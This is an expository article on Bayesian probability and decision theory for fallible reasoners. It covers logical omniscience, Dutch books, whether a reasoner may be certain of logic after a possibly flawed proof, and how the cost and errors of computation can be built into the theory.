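# Probability and decision theory for error-prone reasoners

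## What standard probability and decision theory assume about the reasoner

Bayesian probability theory and expected-utility theory together form the standard mathematical account of how to hold beliefs under uncertainty and how to act on them. The philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey and the statistician Bruno de Finetti independently gave the account its modern form in the 1920s and 1930s. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science sorts its current uses into evaluation (working out how an idealized rational agent would proceed), guidance (as when analysts used Bayesian methods to find the wreck of Air France 447 in the Atlantic) and description (explaining how minds and machines actually work).

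Standard probability and decision theory assume a reasoner who never miscalculates, never misremembers its earlier beliefs and never performs an action other than the one it chose. Real reasoners make all three kinds of error and know that they do. Philosophers, statisticians, psychologists, economists and computer scientists have mostly worked separately on what reasoners should believe and choose given that knowledge.

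### Credences, updating and expected utility

A credence is a degree of belief, written as a number from 0 to 1. The axioms of probability place these conditions on a person's credences:

- every credence lies between 0 and 1;
- a proposition that is true in every possible case has credence 1;
- if two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of their separate credences.

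Credences that obey the axioms are coherent, and most Bayesians hold that rational credences must be.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of John, who wonders whether he has a disease that affects 2.5% of the population. He takes a blood test that is wrong 5% of the time, for both ill and healthy people. Before he gets the result, his credences in the four possibilities sum to 1: ill with a positive test (0.02375), ill with a negative test (0.00125), healthy with a positive test (0.04875) and healthy with a negative test (0.92625).

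When the test comes back positive, John should conditionalize, which means replacing each credence with his earlier credence conditional on what he has learned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks this into steps. John sets his credence in every possibility that the evidence excludes to zero, multiplies the remaining credences by a common factor so that they again sum to 1, and recomputes his other credences from those. His earlier credences in the two remaining possibilities sum to 0.0725, and dividing the one in which he is ill by that sum gives him a credence of about 0.33 that he is ill. He is still probably healthy, because healthy people so outnumber the ill that false positives are about twice as common as true ones.

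To choose an act he also needs utilities, numbers for how much he wants each outcome. The expected utility of an act A is the average utility of its possible outcomes O, each weighted by its probability given the act:

EU(A) = Σ P(O | A) × U(O)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a treatment prevents all harm from the disease but has side effects with a utility of −10 for John, while the untreated disease has a utility of −25. Treatment then has an expected utility of −10, and waiting has an expected utility of −0.33 × 25, or about −8.2. According to the theory, John should wait, and he should choose treatment only if his credence that he is ill rises above 10/25, or 0.4. If he had committed the base-rate fallacy, a common mistake, by forgetting how rare the disease is and taking the test's 95% accuracy for the probability that he is ill, he would have valued waiting at −23.75 and asked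 for the treatment instead.

### Where the theory leaves no room for error

One axiom of standard probability theory requires a reasoner to be certain of some truths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives three versions of it, from weakest to strongest. They require credence 1 in the truths of propositional logic, in all logical truths, or in all necessary truths, which on the usual view include those of arithmetic. Under the two stronger versions, a coherent reasoner is logically omniscient, meaning certain of every logical truth. No mechanical procedure can determine for every sentence whether it is a logical truth, so a reasoner cannot always calculate which sentences should get credence 1.

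The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates how much probability theory demands of a reasoner with an offer of £100 for finding the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from simple facts you are already highly confident of, so the rules of probability require you to be confident of it too, but you are not. Chess is another example. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force a draw. Two ideal Bayesians would know which is true, so if they cared only about winning, they would agree to a draw or one would resign before the first move.

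This problem also arises outside logic and mathematics. Christensen (2007), in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, considers two ordinary factual claims, P and Q, where P entails Q but the reasoner is not quite sure that it does. She will reasonably be a little more confident of P than of P and Q together. But because P entails Q, P is logically equivalent to the conjunction, and coherence requires the same credence in both. Some philosophers require certainty only about logical truths on which the agent has an opinion. This weaker requirement does not help with the factors of 82,717, since anyone who thinks about the offer is likely to form some opinion about them.

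The standard theory also assumes that the reasoner updates without error. To conditionalize, John has to read the test result correctly, remember how common the disease is and do the division. Whatever he conditionalizes on receives credence 1 and keeps it on any further evidence, so if he misread "negative" as "positive", he could not correct the error by conditionalizing again. The rule doesn't allow for forgetting either. The textbook observes that an ideal Bayesian would know what he had for dinner on every day of his life. *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures* (Miller 2022) recounts a case from the philosopher W. J. Talbott, in which a woman is confident about what she ate for breakfast and expects to be less confident in a year's time. She therefore expects to break the rule of conditionalization, though she has done nothing obviously irrational.

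The theory also assumes, less visibly, that the reasoner knows her own credences. The axioms constrain what John believes about the disease but do not mention what he believes about his beliefs. Yet anyone who applies the theory as a method has to consult his own credences, and can get them wrong. Suppose John reports a prior credence of 0.025 that he is ill, but his worrying and his insurance purchases fit 0.10 much better. Starting from 0.10, the same positive test raises his credence to 0.68, well above the threshold for taking the treatment. The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel made this assumption explicit in his account of what he called ideal intellects. As Christensen reports it, ideal intellects are always certain and correct about their own credences, and certain that they are coherent.

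The rule for comparing acts selects the one with the highest expected utility, however thin the margin. John's margin is less than two units, so if he has overrated the side effects by that much, he should have chosen the treatment. Defenders of the rule reply, correctly, that it specifies which act to choose and not how to arrive at the choice. A habit can lead to the best act, and a musician who stopped to compute the value of each possible next note would ruin the performance. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that the ideal agent can skip the computation because it already gives credence 1 to whatever its evidence entails, including the fact that a certain act is best. Schwarz, who wrote the textbook, concludes on his blog, "Reasoning is a sign of cognitive imperfection." The rule makes no allowance for the errors of an agent who has to estimate values, or for an option she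 overlooks, like the soap that a shopper forgets to buy.

Finally, standard decision theory assumes that people can infallibly perform whatever they choose, which the philosopher John Pollock called "action omnipotence". In *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, Pollock (2002) imagines choosing between a film and a book when there is an even chance that a bus strike will make the cinema impossible to reach. The possible strike matters to the choice, but it doesn't change the expected value of going to the film, because that value is an average over what happens if one does go. In another example, you can get ten dollars for wiggling your left index finger ten minutes from now, or a hundred for wiggling the right one, which is paralysed and may or may not have recovered by then. Applied directly, the theory favours the right finger, however unlikely it is to have recovered.

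The natural remedy is to evaluate attempts instead of acts. Trying to move the right finger is then worth a hundred dollars times the probability of success, and is the better bet only if that probability exceeds 0.1. Pollock accepts this for the finger but denies that it works in general. If you believe that a wooden block has gone up in flames, nothing you do would count as trying to paint it red. And since a decision always precedes the act, nobody can be certain when deciding that they will still be able to try. Mullen (2018) instead proposes that a person's options are typically decisions that she is certain she can make. Pollock's cases involve inability, but clumsiness can also keep people from doing what they chose. For example, John may decide to wait and then tick the wrong box on the hospital's form.

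### Kinds of error, and ordinary ignorance

These assumptions can fail in different ways. The example of two friends adding up a restaurant bill, which Miller takes from Christensen, illustrates most of them.

- A *slip* is a random error in one step of a computation, a reading or an act. Miller's examples are skipping a line, adding a line twice and failing to carry. He compares them to hardware faults in a computer, where a sound program returns an arbitrary value.
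- A *bias* is an error that tends in one direction, so that averaging repeated attempts does not remove it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that when people estimate a quantity, such as the distance from New York to Boston, their answers lean towards a random number that the experimenter has just shown them. Ten more guesses with the same number in view would tend to miss on the same side.
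- An *unfinished computation* is reasoning that has not yet reached an answer. Someone who is eight seconds into factoring 82,717 may have made no mistake at all.
- A *faulty computation* is reasoning that departed from its own procedure, whether or not the reasoner can tell.

The categories overlap. A single slip makes a computation faulty, but a biased reasoner can compute without fault. For example, a diner who rounds every item up can follow that rule exactly and still get too high a total every time. A reasoner with an unfinished computation knows that the answer is missing and can decide whether finding it is worth more thought, whereas one who has made a faulty computation typically has an answer and no sense that anything is wrong with it.

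Such errors are different from ignorance of the world. If John, with his credence of 0.33, turns out to be healthy, he has made no error, because he responded correctly to the evidence he had. Christensen likewise describes the ideally rational agent of the philosophical literature as reasoning perfectly from limited information. A second blood test would tell John more about his blood without showing whether he had divided correctly, and rechecking the division would tell him nothing new about his blood. The distinction can be subtle. Friends who read a smudged line on the restaurant bill differently are short of information, whereas a friend who misreads a legible line has made a slip.

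### A sum of twenty steps

Suppose that a woman adds a column of figures in 20 steps, with a 1% chance of a slip at each step, independent of the others. The probability that she gets through without any slip is

0.99^20 ≈ 0.82

which leaves about an 18% chance of at least one. (At 69 steps the chance of a clean run falls just below one half.) She writes down a total. If she knows her error rate and nothing else about the sum, a credence of around 0.82 in that total looks sensible, perhaps slightly more, since two slips can cancel out.

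If arithmetic counts among the necessary truths, a coherent reasoner gives the true total credence 1 and every other total credence 0. The woman's 0.82 is therefore incoherent whether or not she added correctly. If she did, it is too low, and if she made slips that did not cancel, she has put 0.82 on an impossibility. Before she begins, she can coherently have a credence of 0.18 that she will slip somewhere, because whether she slips is a contingent fact about her. But she cannot coherently let that credence reduce her confidence in the correct total. Rounding her confidence up to 1 would not solve the problem. She would match the coherent reasoner in about 82 cases out of 100, but in nearly all the rest she would be certain of a falsehood, and she could not tell which kind of case she was in.

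### An unreachable ideal, and a perfect reasoner without proof

Several philosophers, including Ian Hacking and Christopher Cherniak, have objected that a standard so far beyond human powers has little to do with human beings. The usual defence is that an ideal can guide people who will never reach it. Christensen points out that we already judge one another on scales whose top is probably out of reach, such as how free we are from wishful thinking or how well we keep self-interest out of our predictions about a policy's effects. Similarly, a perfectly efficient car is impossible, but a more efficient car is still better, other things being equal. Lyle Zynda worked out a sense in which one set of incoherent credences can be closer to coherence than another, which gives "closer is better" a definite meaning. Christensen also rejects the argument that such a standard must be attainable because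 "ought" implies "can", since we can call someone with paranoid delusions irrational without suggesting that he could do better.

This seems right as an answer to the complaint that unreachable standards are pointless, but it is less useful to the woman with the column of figures. Raising her credence from 0.82 towards 1 brings her closer to the ideal if her total is correct and further from it if the total is wrong, and she does not know whether it is correct.

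Even an ideal reasoner, who never makes mistakes, would need evidence to be certain of this, because it is a fact about the world. A long record without errors is not enough, because it does not rule out an error at the next step. Introspection is not enough either, because although a thinker can notice some impairments, such as being very tired, others leave her feeling perfectly lucid. She may therefore reason flawlessly and still lack grounds for being certain that she does. Christensen argues that this doubt should affect even her confidence in theorems of logic.

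### What a Dutch book shows

The best-known argument for coherence uses Dutch books, which are sets of bets that are each acceptable by the bettor's own credences but together guarantee her a loss. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a person has credence 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation. She will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the proposition is true and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she spends $105, gets back $100 and loses $5 either way. A Dutch book exists for any credences that violate the probability axioms, and none exists for credences that obey them, provided the permitted bets are suitably restricted.

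Credences that lead her to value a guaranteed $100 at $105 are clearly flawed, but the argument does not settle how to correct them. She could lower the 0.75 to 0.70, lower the 0.30 to 0.25, or change the pair to 0.10 and 0.90, and each of these repairs would protect her equally well. To choose among them, she needs evidence about the proposition and some idea of where her mistake came from. If the 0.75 rests on careful study and the 0.30 on a hurried guess, she should change the 0.30.

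For mistakes in arithmetic, the betting test can even favor a credence that fits the evidence worse. Suppose the woman with the twenty-step sum must name a price for a $1 bet on her total, and a bookmaker who knows the right answer chooses which side to take. Ignoring slips that cancel, her total has about a 0.82 probability of being right. At a price of $0.82, she loses $0.18 if it is right and $0.82 if it is wrong, an expected loss of about $0.30. At a price of $1, she loses nothing if it is right and $1 if it is wrong, an expected loss of about $0.18. She therefore does better by announcing a certainty that her error rate does not support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Dutch books says that an extreme price on an unsettled logical claim may avoid the loss even though a middling credence reflects the evidence better. The entry doubts that rationality requires people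 to find every inconsistency that comes from failing to grasp some complicated logical truth, which it considers hopeless for most of us. Refusing to hold any opinion would also avoid the loss, but would hardly be more rational than a credence that takes the incomplete evidence into account. The entry concludes only that, under idealizing assumptions about how credences bear on the value of bets, incoherence is a defect in how a person evaluates her options.

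A Dutch book whose bets are spread over time can guarantee a loss for anyone who expects to depart from conditionalization. That includes the person in Talbott's example who forgets what she had for breakfast and, according to Miller, all of us. The textbook remedy is not to forget, but she can't decide to do that.

Sobel describes a further bet, against a person who is coherent but not quite certain of it. She will agree to pay a sum if she is coherent, in return for a sufficiently large prize if she is not. A bookmaker who examines her credences sees that they are coherent and collects. Christensen replies that this is not a true Dutch book, since logic alone does not guarantee her loss. The bookmaker wins because he knows a fact about her that she does not know for certain, and anyone can lose money this way to a better-informed opponent.

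## Whether a fallible reasoner may be certain of logic and arithmetic

The woman who added up a column in twenty steps had good reason for a credence of about 0.82 in her total, but a coherent credence had to be 1 or 0. Christensen turns this conflict into a general argument, which he applies to reasoners who never make mistakes as well as to those who do.

### The argument from a doubtful proof

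Suppose that a logician proves a fairly complicated theorem, T. She checks the proof several times and is extremely confident of it. But she knows from balancing her chequebook that she can go over a calculation repeatedly and still miss an error. Let M be the claim that, in believing T, she has come to believe something false because of a mistake in her thinking. The argument then has four steps:

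1. T is a truth of logic, so coherence requires her to have credence 1 in it.
2. Her record of mistakes gives her reason for some credence in M, however small.
3. If M is true, T is false. So her credence that T is false should be at least as high as her credence in M.
4. Her credence in T should therefore be below 1, which makes her incoherent.

As Christensen puts it, a fallible reasoner who has proved a logical truth T should not bet her house against a nickel on her proof. She may be able to give T a credence of 1, as coherence requires, but she would be less rational if she did.

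She cannot confine the incoherence to T either. Suppose she has credence 0.01 that T is false and 0.30 that it will rain tomorrow. Since T cannot be false, "either T is false or it will rain tomorrow" is logically equivalent to "it will rain tomorrow". Equivalent claims must get the same credence, so her credence in the first should be 0.30. But "T is false" and "it will rain tomorrow" cannot both be true, so the addition rule requires 0.31, and any credence she picks will break at least one of these rules.

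She might try to resist step 2. A proof is the best possible reason for believing a theorem, and a proof of T is also a proof that M is false, so why not be certain of both? Christensen answers with a story about a friend called Jocko. The logician has coffee with Jocko and then proves T, her palms sweating with excitement. A trusted colleague comes in and tells her that Jocko has been slipping a drug into people's coffee. The drug makes 99% of those who take it strongly prone to errors in reasoning, and the other 1% are immune. Its victims notice nothing wrong with their thinking, though most of them find that their palms are unusually sweaty. (Thin air can impair a pilot just as imperceptibly.)

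She would clearly be irrational to dismiss this report by pointing to her proof. But the argument for certainty did not depend on the doubt being mild, so if it fails in the case of Jocko's drug, it also fails in the case of the chequebook. The argument fails even if she is one of the immune 1% and her proof is flawless. She is then better off than a drugged colleague in that she has made no mistake, but she has heard the same report and has no independent reason to think she is immune.

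### Why a perfect reasoner has the same problem

A reasoner who never errs may still lack grounds for being certain that she never errs. It might seem that this need not affect her confidence in T. Her general reliability is contingent, but "M is false" follows from T and is therefore a truth of logic. Perhaps she can be certain that M is false while still unsure how good she is at logic.

Christensen replies by multiplying the theorems. There is nothing special about T, so if she may be certain of it, she may be equally certain of 10,000 others. Suppose, for illustration, that the evidence supports an estimate that she is right about 99.9% of the theorems she accepts, with independent errors. The chance of accepting 10,000 in a row without a mistake is then

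0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045

or about 1 in 22,000. But if she is certain of each theorem and remembers which ones she has accepted, she must believe that she has just done it. She would have to conclude that she had been extraordinarily lucky, or that she was far more reliable than her evidence suggested. Nor can she treat the run as evidence of her skill. That would be like reading a car's fuel gauge to find out how much fuel is in the tank, and then congratulating the gauge on getting it right. Finding her theorems in a textbook would count for something, and so would proving them again, because either check could have gone against her.

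Christensen thinks a fallible reasoner should not be certain even that everything is identical to itself, because a drug or a demon could make a falsehood seem just as obvious. If all theorems look that obvious to a perfect reasoner, she still cannot rule out that something has interfered with her sense of what is obvious.

He traces the problem to three ideals, each of them attractive:

- *Logic*: a person's credences should be coherent.
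- *Evidence*: her beliefs, at least about contingent matters, should be proportioned to her evidence.
- *Integration*: her beliefs about a subject should reflect what she believes about the reliability of the thinking behind them.

A perfect reasoner with ordinary, limited evidence can satisfy the first two by being certain of T and unsure of her own faculties, but she then violates the third. Christensen calls this result Murphy's Law for epistemology. If she may have gone wrong about T, something has gone wrong, because she either ignores that possibility or fails to respect logic.

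Changing the ideal reasoner does not obviously help. An omniscient reasoner might satisfy all three ideals, but she would have no intermediate credences, which are what a theory of uncertainty is supposed to be about. Another option is a reasoner who never thinks about her own beliefs. Christensen compares her to someone who is absolutely certain that it is four o'clock because it has never occurred to her that her watch might be wrong.

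### Why conditionalization cannot lower a certainty

Bayesians normally handle new evidence by conditionalizing on it, so the natural suggestion is that the logician should conditionalize on her colleague's report. A short proof shows that this cannot work. Suppose that P(T) = 1, so that P(not-T) = 0, and let E be any evidence to which she gave some positive credence beforehand. Then

P(not-T | E) = P(not-T and E) / P(E) ≤ P(not-T) / P(E) = 0

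and so P(T | E) = 1. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey devised a more general rule for evidence that is itself uncertain. His rule sets the new credence in T to a weighted average of her old credences in T conditional on each way the evidence might be. Each of those is 1, so the average is 1 as well. A coherent logician can become almost certain that Jocko has drugged her and that his drug ruins most people's proofs, without becoming any less confident of T.

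Schwarz's remark that reasoning is a sign of cognitive imperfection helps to explain this. An ideal Bayesian agent already had credence 1 in T before she wrote out the proof. The proof did not raise her credence, so discrediting the proof cannot lower it. The model does not include reasoning, so it cannot include the discovery that some reasoning was faulty.

W. J. Talbott, the philosopher who devised the breakfast example, calls any reasoning that lowers a credence from 1 "certainty-reducing reasoning". He concludes that no form of conditionalization can show how such reasoning could be rational. In one of his examples, Ian considers the trillionth digit of π. He has read on good authority that the ten digits appear about equally often in that stretch of the expansion, and he knows nothing else relevant, so he gives each digit a credence of 0.1. His friend Dewey is certain, on a hunch, that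 the digit is 2, and he happens to be right.

If Ian and Dewey are both certain of the axioms of mathematics, coherence requires both to be certain that the digit is 2, but only Dewey is. Measures of how incoherent a person's credences are also favour Dewey. Talbott thinks this is plainly backwards. Once Dewey realizes he has only a hunch, he should lower his credence from 1 to 0.1, and a Bayesian cannot represent that change as rational. Formal systems that give theorems intermediate credences would allow Ian's credence of 0.1, but the early ones still require certainty about the truths of propositional logic, and Christensen sees no reason why Jocko's drug should leave that certainty intact.

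### Keeping omniscience as an ideal

*Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience* (Smithies 2015) argues that the conflict arises only for imperfect reasoners. Smithies first defends treating logic differently from matters of fact. If a demon feeds someone false sensations, she is misinformed but still rational. If the demon instead makes contradictions seem true to her, and she believes them, he has damaged her rationality. Smithies also borrows an example from Christensen. Kelly knows that she is near a grizzly cub, and that anyone near a grizzly cub is in danger, but she doesn't conclude that she is in danger. Cherry doesn't draw that conclusion about Kelly either, but only because she doesn't know where Kelly is, so only Kelly has reasoned badly. Someone who eliminated every lapse like Kelly's would be logically omniscient.

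According to Smithies, the truth of T gives everyone conclusive justification for believing it, whether or not they have proved it. But people can have a justification they cannot use. Someone who glances at a hen with 48 speckles may have a visual experience that justifies believing there are 48, but if she says "48" she is only guessing, because she could as easily have said 47 or 49. The report about Jocko puts an ordinary logician in a similar position. She still has her justification for T but cannot use it properly, because she would have accepted a flawed proof just as readily. By ordinary standards, she should lower her credence. A perfect reasoner would not have accepted a flawed proof, so she may remain certain of T and even bet her house against the nickel.

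This account also yields better advice than "get closer to coherence", which did not help the woman with the column of figures. Suppose someone faces 50 theorems and 50 logical falsehoods, too complicated for her to tell apart. If she raised her credence in the 50 theorems, she would be closer to the ideal, but only by luck. Smithies says that she should have credence 0.5 in each claim, because ordinary standards call for the best option that she can reach by sufficiently good reasoning. He compares her to a squash player who has just suffered a humiliating defeat. Ideally the player would shake his opponent's hand, but he is so angry that he might hit his opponent with the racquet, so he should leave the court at once.

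Smithies's view is weakest in what it requires the perfect reasoner to believe about herself. In *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic*, Skipper imagines such a reasoner, Dr. Smart, who learns that someone slipped her a drug that probably impaired her reasoning while she was writing a proof. On Smithies's view, she should think that her proof is probably flawed but that its conclusion is certainly true. A flawed proof reaches a true conclusion only by accident, so she must regard herself as lucky. If this happens with a long series of theorems, she must believe that she has had an incredible run of luck, which Skipper considers patently irrational.

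Smithies accepts that Dr. Smart should doubt the quality of her reasoning, but he thinks this gives her no reason to change her mind about T. He points to a case in which a demon has corrupted the way someone forms beliefs but has kept the beliefs themselves in line with the evidence. His defence works in that case because the person's conclusions are still sound. Dr. Smart has no assurance that hers are, since everything she knows about the drug suggests that it produces wrong answers. Skipper's objection therefore seems to stand.

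### What else would have to go

In *Rationality's Fixed Point*, Titelbaum defends requirements of certainty about logic by arguing that giving them up would also mean giving up a very plausible principle. The principle is that if one claim entails another, a person should be at least as confident of the second as of the first. For example, nobody should be more confident that the Yankees will win the World Series than that they will play in it. Every claim entails every logical truth, so by this principle a person should be at least as confident of each logical truth as of anything else.

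A reasoner who need not be certain of logical truths can be more confident in a claim than in what follows from it. Suppose she has credence 0.95, not 1, that if all humans are mortal then the human Socrates is mortal. She can then be up to 0.05 more confident that all humans are mortal than that Socrates is. Learning that Socrates is mortal may also fail to support the generalization for her, although Bayesian theories exist largely to capture such support. Titelbaum concludes that giving up logical omniscience entirely means also giving up requirements of consistency and good inference.

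He extends this idea from logic to rationality itself. His *fixed-point thesis* is that "mistakes about the requirements of rationality are mistakes of rationality." The thesis covers only what one could in principle work out without observation, so misreading a rule on a napkin is not a mistake of this kind. He derives the thesis from the premise that it is irrational to have an attitude while believing that rationality forbids it in one's situation. This premise also rules out level-splitting, or epistemic akrasia, which is holding a belief while thinking that one's evidence probably does not support it.

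For the central case, suppose that rationality requires someone to hold a certain belief but also permits her to think that the belief is forbidden. If she does think so, she either lacks the belief and fails to do what rationality requires, or holds it and does what she thinks rationality forbids. Either way she is irrational, so rationality could not have permitted her to think the belief forbidden.

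Titelbaum admits that his view has the surprising consequence that a person's total evidence can never mislead her about what rationality requires of her. This is hard to accept, because people learn about rationality from teachers, books and their own arguments, and any of these can be wrong. The philosopher Brian Weatherson supports this objection with a case about ethics. Frances correctly believes that lying is permissible to prevent a serious wrong, until brilliant Kantian professors convince her otherwise. A man with an axe then asks where her flatmate is. Weatherson says she should lie, and should also believe that lying is wrong.

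Titelbaum replies that any reason to believe the professors is equally a reason to act as they advise, so Weatherson cannot count their testimony for one and ignore it for the other. This is a good defence of the ban, but it does not make the consequence easier to believe.

The thesis also doesn't settle whether rationality requires the logician to stay certain of T or to lower her credence after hearing about Jocko. It implies that, whichever is required, no evidence can entitle her to think that the other is required. Titelbaum also allows that rationality may require certainty only about logical truths that are sufficiently obvious to the person concerned, and the total of a twenty-step sum may not be obvious enough.

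### Conflicting ideals, or no ideal of omniscience

Christensen keeps all three of his ideals and accepts that they conflict. Scientists often have to trade a theory's simplicity against its fit with the data, without concluding that either is worthless. He likewise thinks that more coherent beliefs are better when other things are equal, but that in the drug report case they are not. Philosophers can keep using coherent model agents if they stop calling them ideally rational. Dutch book arguments already make a similar simplification when they assume a bettor who cares only about money.

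Skipper objects that this leaves Dr. Smart with requirements she cannot jointly meet. Many philosophers hold that someone who ought to buy coffee and ought to buy cake ought to buy both, and that nobody can be required to do what is logically impossible. Christensen has to reject one of these principles. A more damaging objection is that the conflict view does not determine which ideal should give way, even though it seems clear that Dr. Smart should become less confident. If Christensen ranks the ideals to get this answer, his position becomes hard to distinguish from denying that ideal rationality requires omniscience.

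Christensen suspects that whether to call the appropriately doubtful logician ideally rational is largely a verbal matter. Still, he has a reason for keeping logic among the ideals. Two people might have the same record of small errors and the same good opinion of their own reasoning, but one reaches a conclusion flawlessly while the other reaches it through her usual blunders. A rule based only on whether each seems to have a proof, and on how reliable she has reason to think she is, would treat their beliefs alike. Christensen thinks the first person's belief is more rational. An adequate theory would therefore have to take account of both a person's actual reasoning and her doubts about it, and he expects this to be hard to do in a formal system.

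Skipper denies that ideal rationality requires logical omniscience. He applies this even to perfect reasoners who have no evidence about their own reliability, since without evidence they could hardly be certain that they never err. He tentatively suggests that logic restricts the steps a person may take in reasoning but doesn't substantially restrict the beliefs she may end up with. That would explain what is wrong with the blunderer, who has taken an invalid step.

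But as Titelbaum warns, if logic does not restrict combinations of beliefs, there may be nothing wrong with having credence 0.3 that the Yankees will win the World Series and 0.2 that they will play in it. Skipper would have to show that every such combination results from a faulty step, which he leaves for another occasion. His position on the drug case is stronger, since even Smithies agrees that an ordinary person should lower her credence there.

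### Giving up 0 and 1

A more radical proposal is that nobody should ever have a credence of exactly 0 or 1. Philosophers have long found this attractive for matters of observation. Talbott gives the example of Francis Crick and James Watson, whose Cambridge colleagues tried to find a structure for a protein chain that fit all the experimental evidence. They lost the race to Linus Pauling, who ignored a result that did not fit his model. Crick and Watson concluded that they should not rely too heavily on any single result. If they had started out certain of their data, conditionalization could not have led them to that conclusion. Partly because of such cases, David Lewis and Jeffrey held that a rational person is never completely certain of an empirical claim. This restriction leaves the axioms intact, but it doesn't help with T.

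In his 2008 essay *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky rewrites credences as odds. The logarithm of the odds, log₁₀(p / (1 − p)), is 0 for a credence of 0.5, about 1 for 0.9, 2 for 0.99 and 3 for 0.999. Each piece of evidence adds or subtracts an amount that depends on how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if the claim is false. A credence of 1 lies at infinity, so no finite amount of evidence can raise a credence between 0 and 1 all the way to 1.

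The companion essay *Infinite Certainty* applies the idea to 2 + 2 = 4. A person who claims to be 99.99% confident of it implies that she could make 10,000 independent statements with equal confidence and get about one wrong. If she claims certainty, she implies that she could make such statements forever without a mistake.

The argument is persuasive for anyone who starts out unsure of T. It does not refute a defender of omniscience, who holds that an ideal reasoner has a credence of 1 in T from the start, without needing to accumulate evidence.

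Ruling out certainty about logical truths would take more than deleting the axiom that assigns credence 1 to whatever is true in every possible case. If someone has credence 0.7 that it will rain and 0.3 that it will not, the addition rule still gives her credence 1 that it will either rain or not rain. She could keep the addition rule and cap her credence in that disjunction at 0.999, with credences of, say, 0.7 and 0.299. She would then regard $70 and $29.90 as fair prices for tickets that pay $100 on rain and on no rain, respectively. A bookmaker could buy both tickets from her for $99.90 and collect $100 from her whatever the weather. The definition of conditional probability would also need changing, because it makes the probability of rain given rain equal to 1.

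Yudkowsky recognizes that standard proofs rely on probabilities that sum to 1, and hopes someone will find a way to derive the same results without absolute certainty. Talbott instead drops the axioms as requirements on human beings, and proposes separate principles for how people should adjust their confidence when they learn about their own reliability.

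## Unfinished computation and faulty computation

Ian has a credence of 0.1 that the trillionth digit of π is 2 because he has not computed the digit, not because he made a mistake. He could compute it in principle. Since 1950, statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists have built several theories for reasoners like him, who have worked out only some of the consequences of what they know. The woman with the column of figures has finished her computation, but her total may be wrong. A theory of what Ian should believe may not help her. Theories of this kind largely replace logical omniscience with an algorithm that is assumed to run correctly, though there are partial exceptions.

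### Savage's challenge and Hacking's reply

In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage, who had given expected-utility theory one of its standard forms, described a person who must risk money on a remote digit of π. The theory requires her to compute the digit, even if doing so costs more than she could win. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking or whether that would lead to paradox, "as I am inclined to believe but unable to demonstrate." In *The Algorithmic Mind*, Icard (2014) finds here both the problem of logical omniscience and the problem of how to compare different ways of spending time on thought.

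Hacking replied to both in the same journal issue, in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*. He responded to the first by weakening coherence, so that a person must be at least as confident of a claim as of one that entails it only once she has established the entailment. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) point out in *Logical Induction* that this leaves open what her credence should be before then.

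It also doesn't help her with the possibility that her answer is wrong. Under Hacking's rule, a logician may be unsure of theorem T until she has proved it, and then she must be certain. That is when her colleague tells her about Jocko's drug. If she made a mistake, she never proved T, but she cannot tell this from her own point of view.

On the second problem, Hacking pointed to scientists who estimate a quantity by Monte Carlo simulation, which means drawing many random cases and averaging the results, because an exact calculation would take too long. Icard shows that standard decision theory can justify this. It treats a computation E as an experiment with possible results o and a cost c(E), and compares acting now with acting after the result:

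V(E) = Σ P(o) × (expected utility of the best act, given o) − c(E)

In his example, a scientist has to tell the authorities whether the roads will be icy, and ice is as likely as not. A report of ice is worth 15 if correct and −20 if mistaken. A report of no ice is worth 10 if correct and −25 if mistaken. She can run a simulation or an exact calculation, either of which subtracts 2.5 from that value. The simulation has a 0.75 chance of being right. The exact calculation has a 0.9 chance of being right if it finishes, but a 0.6 chance of never finishing. She can find out beforehand whether it would finish, which subtracts 1.

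| What the scientist does | Expected utility after costs |
|---|---|
| Reports ice at once | −2.5 |
| Attempts the exact calculation, and reports ice if it fails | −0.4 |
| Runs the simulation | 1.25 |
| Finds out whether the exact calculation would finish, then picks a method | 2.35 |

The last two values differ from Icard's, −1.125 and 0.825, because he made arithmetic errors. If the simulation predicts ice, reporting ice is worth 0.75 × 15 − 0.25 × 20, or 6.25. If it predicts none, reporting none is worth 1.25. The average is 3.75, and subtracting the cost leaves 1.25. The last strategy is the best on either set of figures. But the formula gives the correct value of a computation only if it is applied correctly, and errors like these can change a decision. If the scientist had to choose between the two calculations without checking first, she would choose the exact one using Icard's figures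 and the simulation using the correct ones.

### Thinking as a kind of experiment

The idea of treating thought as an experiment comes from the statistician I. J. Good. He used the term "dynamic probability" for a credence that can change through thinking alone, without any new observation. Icard gives the example of a driver choosing between two highways. If she had to choose immediately, she would pick more or less at random. Given a minute, she can ask herself how heavy the traffic usually is at this hour, or whether she has heard about roadworks. She does not know her answers in advance, but she can know that the traffic question is likely to be more useful. Good also distinguished type I rationality, which ignores the time and effort of reasoning, from type II, which takes them into account.

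This approach can accommodate some faulty computation. The woman who added the column can treat her total as a reading from an instrument that is right 82% of the time. The result o is then "I got this total", and her credence that the total is correct, given o, is 0.82. The formula does not require the answers she gets from herself to be accurate, and Icard describes the mind as generating them noisily.

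She does need to know how noisy they are, and to make no slip when she weighs them. Icard also requires her current credence to equal the average of the credences she might have after further thought, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that the logician has credence 0.5 in T but expects another hour of drugged thought to leave her at 0.9 whether or not T is true. That average is then 0.9, so she violates the condition. The philosopher Brian Skyrms says that people who violate a condition of this kind expect something "brainwashing, delusional, or otherwise epistemologically pathological". That describes her situation well, but the theory of dynamic probability excludes her case, so it can handle slips of a known frequency better than a bias she expects.

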